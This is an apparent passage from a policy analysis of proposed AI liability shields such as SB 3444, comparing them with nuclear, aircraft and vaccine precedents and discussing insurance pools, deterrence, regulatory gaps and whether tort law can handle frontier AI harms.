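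Evidence from past liability shields supports only a limited prediction about these bills. Viscusi and Moore found that moderate liability costs were associated with more research and very high costs with less. A negligence rule for chatbots would probably encourage safer designs without driving large developers away. Strict liability for every downstream harm could lead some companies to abandon useful products, especially in medicine.

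### Insurance and shared premiums

Several experts favor requiring AI developers to carry insurance rather than only limiting their liability. Bullock told Politico that an insurance requirement would be "a decent step" because insurers would have to estimate the risks realistically. Trout, who studied insurance at nuclear plants, proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit and requiring them to insure that liability. The limit would still shield developers from liability above it, but victims could count on some money, which they could not under SB 3444.

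A pool like the nuclear industry's could provide more coverage than a single insurer would. If five frontier developers shared the cost of a disaster equally, the one that caused it would pay 20%, compared with about 1% for a reactor owner. Each developer would therefore have much more reason than a reactor owner to prevent its own accidents and to worry about its rivals'. But with so few members, each would have to contribute about $3.3 billion to match the $16.3 billion behind the nuclear cap.

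AI developers would also find it harder to inspect one another than nuclear utilities did, because they compete directly and guard their training methods. Utilities in different regions rarely competed for customers when they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). An independent inspector could reduce this problem, but it would need enough access to find weaknesses that the developer had missed.

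Insurers have little history to use in pricing cover for disasters caused by AI. They also rely on accidents happening separately, whereas a flaw in one widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day. By July 2026, insurers were increasingly interested in excluding AI risks from their policies, according to Claims Journal. If nobody would sell the cover, a legal requirement to buy it would act as a ban unless the government provided it.

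Weil objects to government coverage of AI's worst risks because nuclear power had a regulator that knew what to require. Providing coverage without such a regulator, Weil told Politico, "would be like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". Less was known about nuclear power at first than this comparison suggests. Congress had very little knowledge of accident risks when it set the liability cap in 1957, though reactors did need a federal license before they could run.

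### Where AI differs from the earlier industries

A broad shield would be more dangerous for AI than it was for aircraft or vaccines because AI has no federal safety regulator. Three states require frontier developers to publish safety plans, but developers do not need federal approval to release a model. In this respect, AI is closer to guns and social media. A shield would do less harm if Congress created a strong regulator and the shield took effect only once that regulator was working.

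AI also changes much faster than Congress corrects its mistakes. Among the earlier shields that Congress or the courts narrowed, the fastest correction took five years. In the four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, developers moved from selling chatbots to selling agents that act on their own. A badly drafted shield could therefore cover several generations of products that its sponsors never considered. This is a reason for a short expiry date, though industries have often won extensions.

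Lawsuits are also less useful because AI changes quickly. A developer building a model in 2027 may learn little from a verdict about a 2024 model. The verdict can still matter if it concerns a decision that companies keep making, such as whether to act when staff report a dangerous user.

AI is harder to shield from liability because it has many uses. The aircraft law could rely on a delivery date, but the same AI model may write software, advise a patient and talk to a lonely teenager. A clause written for one use may accidentally cover the others. This makes litigation over wording more likely and favors narrow protection for particular uses over a general shield for developers.

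A developer worth $200 billion that causes $1 trillion in harm can pay at most a fifth of it, so immunity for that disaster would remove less deterrence than it seems to. But SB 3444 would have applied from $1 billion in property damage, far less than a large company can pay. Meta, for example, agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle the states' child-safety cases. For accidents above the bill's threshold that a developer could still pay for, the shield would remove an effective deterrent.

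Smaller developers reach the limit of what they can pay much sooner. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The bankruptcy is some evidence that lawsuits can help push an AI company out of the market, though Character.AI had also struggled to earn money. Expanding liability cannot be enough by itself, however, because people with claims against a bankrupt developer may recover little.

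The AI industry as a whole is not struggling as DuPont's customers or the DTP makers were. Florida states in its complaint that AI accounts for over a third of the value of the American stock market. Unless liability starts to drive developers out of useful markets, a shield has little decline to reverse, and the record predicts a small benefit to supply.

### Whether tort law can handle frontier AI

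A more basic objection to this litigation is that tort law was made for familiar accidents. A jury deciding whether a driver was careless can rely on common experience, but there is no settled custom for how a careful company tests a model that might help someone build a weapon. Different juries could demand incompatible precautions. The user, the developer and the company that built an app around the model may all have contributed to the harm, and a court may need years to divide the blame. These are the main reasons to prefer standards set in advance, as Ball does.

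They are weaker reasons to block lawsuits before those standards exist. A regulator would face the same scientific uncertainty, and courts can act on a danger that no legislature predicted. Plaintiffs have also made specific allegations about what OpenAI's staff knew, which a published safety plan might not include.

The objection is strongest where knowing about a danger creates liability. OpenAI argues in the Florida State University case that it could not have known of the gunman's plan, while the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits rely on the claim that its staff did know of a danger. If courts punish only companies that notice threats, a developer could reduce its legal risk by monitoring fewer conversations. Prodigy faced the same problem in 1995, when screening messages made it liable for the ones it missed. Congress could fix this for AI without a broad shield by providing that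 monitoring for danger does not by itself make a developer liable, while leaving developers responsible for ignoring a specific warning.
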